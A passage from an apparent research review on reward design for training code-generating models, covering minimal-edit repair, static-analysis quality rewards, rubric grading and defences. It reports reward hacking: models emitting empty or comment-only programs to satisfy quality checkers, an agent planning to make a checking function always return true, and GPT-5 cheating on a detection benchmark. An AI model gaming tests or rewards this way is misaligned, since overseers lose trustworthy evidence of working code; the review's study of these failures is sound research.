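| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the kinds of bugs it had seen in training. The model made very few unnecessary edits when fixing new bugs, but this measure counts only the 45.8% it solved. Fine-tuning also lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning was the only method that didn't lower that score.

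A second experiment included the untrained model, which the table omits. With exactly one planted bug per program, reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate barely changed (74.5% before and 75.3% after).

The same study tested a reward based only on passing tests. The resulting model still made bulky repairs, with an excess of 0.189, nearly four times the 0.050 from the full reward. Its pass rate was also lower (73.5% against 78.2%). Without measurements of an untrained model on the same programs, it is unclear whether training on tests made the repairs bulkier.

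The training also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java, a language that wasn't in the training data. The 4-billion-parameter model's average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. Because so few repairs passed, these sizes come from a small and probably easy set of bugs. Training only a small set of added weights worked nearly as well as training the whole model, so the researchers described minimal editing as a stylistic preference rather than a new skill.

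Supervised training can do better if it separates the code to keep from the code to change. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) aligns each buggy program with its fixed version and marks the tokens the fix preserved. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method reduced the average edit distance by up to 32.6% and raised the pass rate by up to 65.6% in relative terms. Success rates were still low. On one set of real Java bugs, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 10.1%, compared with 5.9% for an earlier method that also aims for small patches.

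### Adding code quality to the reward

Small edits matter for repairs, but new code needs other measures. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined test results with warnings from MyPy, a tool that checks the types of values in Python code. The reward was an average of two scores: the share of tests passed, and a quality score of 1 if MyPy found no problems or 0 if it found any. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 519 programming problems:

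| Method | Passes all tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reward for both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward greatly improved quality as measured by MyPy without lowering the test score, and it did far better than the prompt. But MyPy measures a narrow kind of quality: it reports a missing type annotation but passes a long function full of copied code if the types are right. The study also used MyPy for both the reward and the final measurement, so the result shows that the model learned to pass MyPy's checks, not that its code became easier to maintain.

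The tests-only row shows little sign that training on tests made this kind of quality worse. But on database tasks, the share of programs without a detected security flaw fell from 88.2% to 5.9% after tests-only training, while the share that passed the tests rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Code that pastes user input straight into a database query works in an ordinary test, but it lets an attacker run their own commands. Training on tests can therefore damage a quality that the tests don't cover, although this evidence concerns security, not sloppiness.

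*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) built a library of broader automatic quality measures, then trained one model with them in the reward and a control model without them. People who compared the two models' answers judged the quality-trained model's code to be better, and it was correct at least as often. Because the human judgements weren't part of the reward, they are stronger evidence than a higher score on the library itself.

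Some rewards use ordinary style checkers. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tests one based on Pylint, which detects problems such as unused variables, unreachable code and excessive complexity. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) includes warnings from a similar tool, Ruff, as one weighted part of the reward.

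Rubrics can cover qualities that such tools miss. *Orchard* (2026) has a language model grade an agent's work on seven criteria during training. One, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the patch is small, fixes the root cause and stays within files the agent has read. The other six, worth 0.85 together, concern how well the agent tested its own work, so a sprawling patch with excellent testing could still get a high grade. The rubric scores rose during training, but the agent was trained to raise them, so the rise isn't independent evidence of better patches.

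*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used rubrics to choose among finished patches and left training on them for future work. It found that some automatically written criteria were redundant or too specific, and training on overly specific criteria could teach a model to reject good solutions.

### When a metric becomes the target

Any measure used as a reward can be satisfied in ways its designers didn't intend. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments, a model rewarded only for quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which left no faults for a tool to find. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which effectively empty output also got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index.

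Less extreme shortcuts are harder to spot. A penalty on line count favours the version of `mean` that divides by `(len(xs) or 1)` over the clearer two-line guard. Zhu and colleagues' measure counts tokens and ignores comments and formatting, so squeezing several statements onto one line doesn't lower the count. Leaving out error handling that no test covers would still lower it.

A penalty on the size of the change can discourage useful refactoring. In the earlier example, five functions check for an empty list before they call `mean`, and a sixth doesn't. Suppose each check takes two lines, and the reward for a correct fix is 1 minus 0.01 for every changed line. Adding a sixth check changes 2 lines, for a reward of 0.98. Moving the check into `mean` and deleting the other five changes 12 lines, for a reward of 0.88, so training would favour adding the sixth check.

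Penalising net growth instead would reverse that choice. The sixth check adds 2 lines and would score 0.98, while the refactoring removes 8 lines overall and would score 1.08. But deleting 8 lines of useful comments would get the same bonus.

This matters for long projects because agents on SlopCodeBench already tend to copy code when they should reorganise it. A model trained to make the smallest possible change might copy even more. Zhu and colleagues' results cover only isolated repairs, so they can't show whether this would happen.

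Limits on complexity encourage agents to split functions, and splitting one complex function into three can reduce erosion to zero without making the code any easier to follow. The anti-slop prompt told agents to avoid giant functions, so some of the fall in erosion may come from such splits. The prompt also warned against "a ton of helper methods", which should have discouraged the worst of them.

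Adding a metric to the reward may not improve that metric. When Zhu and colleagues added cognitive complexity to a reward that included edit distance, the model's repairs increased complexity by 0.769 points on average, compared with 0.185 without the complexity term and 0.677 with a reward for correctness alone. The researchers suspect that complexity is too coarse a measure for small repairs, many of which don't change it.

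### Which defences have researchers tried?

The most common defence is to make quality count only if the code works. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends making secondary rewards depend on correct execution where possible. A weighted average doesn't do this. Under Yao and colleagues' reward, a program that runs and has flawless types but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one annotation. The reward still worked in their experiments, probably because a program could earn more by doing well on both parts of it.

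*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses a stricter rule, penalising large edits only in correct repairs and only once enough of the model's attempts at a task succeed. This is meant to avoid discouraging edits that a correct repair needs. It also fits the arithmetic above, where a size penalty made little difference until most attempts passed. The method needs no reference solution because it compares the sizes of the model's own repairs.

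*BoostAPR* (2026) limits the penalty for large edits. If the limit is lower than the reward for passing the tests, a working patch of any length can't score below one that fails them all. But once the penalty reaches the limit, making the patch longer doesn't lower its score any further.

All these rules depend on the tests, and models can cheat on those too. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites one training run in which an agent planned to make a checking function always return "true", and a benchmark designed to detect such tricks, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Code written to satisfy particular tests can look short and tidy, so a quality term might not penalise it.

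Researchers can also judge the code by measures that weren't part of the reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* tested a technique that repeatedly gave a model a few analyser warnings to fix and kept each revision only if the visible tests passed and the number of warnings fell. This left between 7.5 and 10.5 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than choosing the best of four solutions. But a language model that judged readability gave lower scores to the code from all four models, and cognitive complexity hardly improved.

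Training had a similar result. In the review, two Gemma models were trained with a reward for code that passed the tests with no analyser warnings. Their code had over 6 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the best of four solutions from the models without this training. Differences in complexity, readability and security test results were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Combining tests with an analyser prevented empty programs, but it mainly taught the models to avoid that analyser's warnings.

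Of the 124 training studies in the review, 114 measured whether the code still worked, but only 15 measured any aspect of code quality other than the one they were trying to improve.
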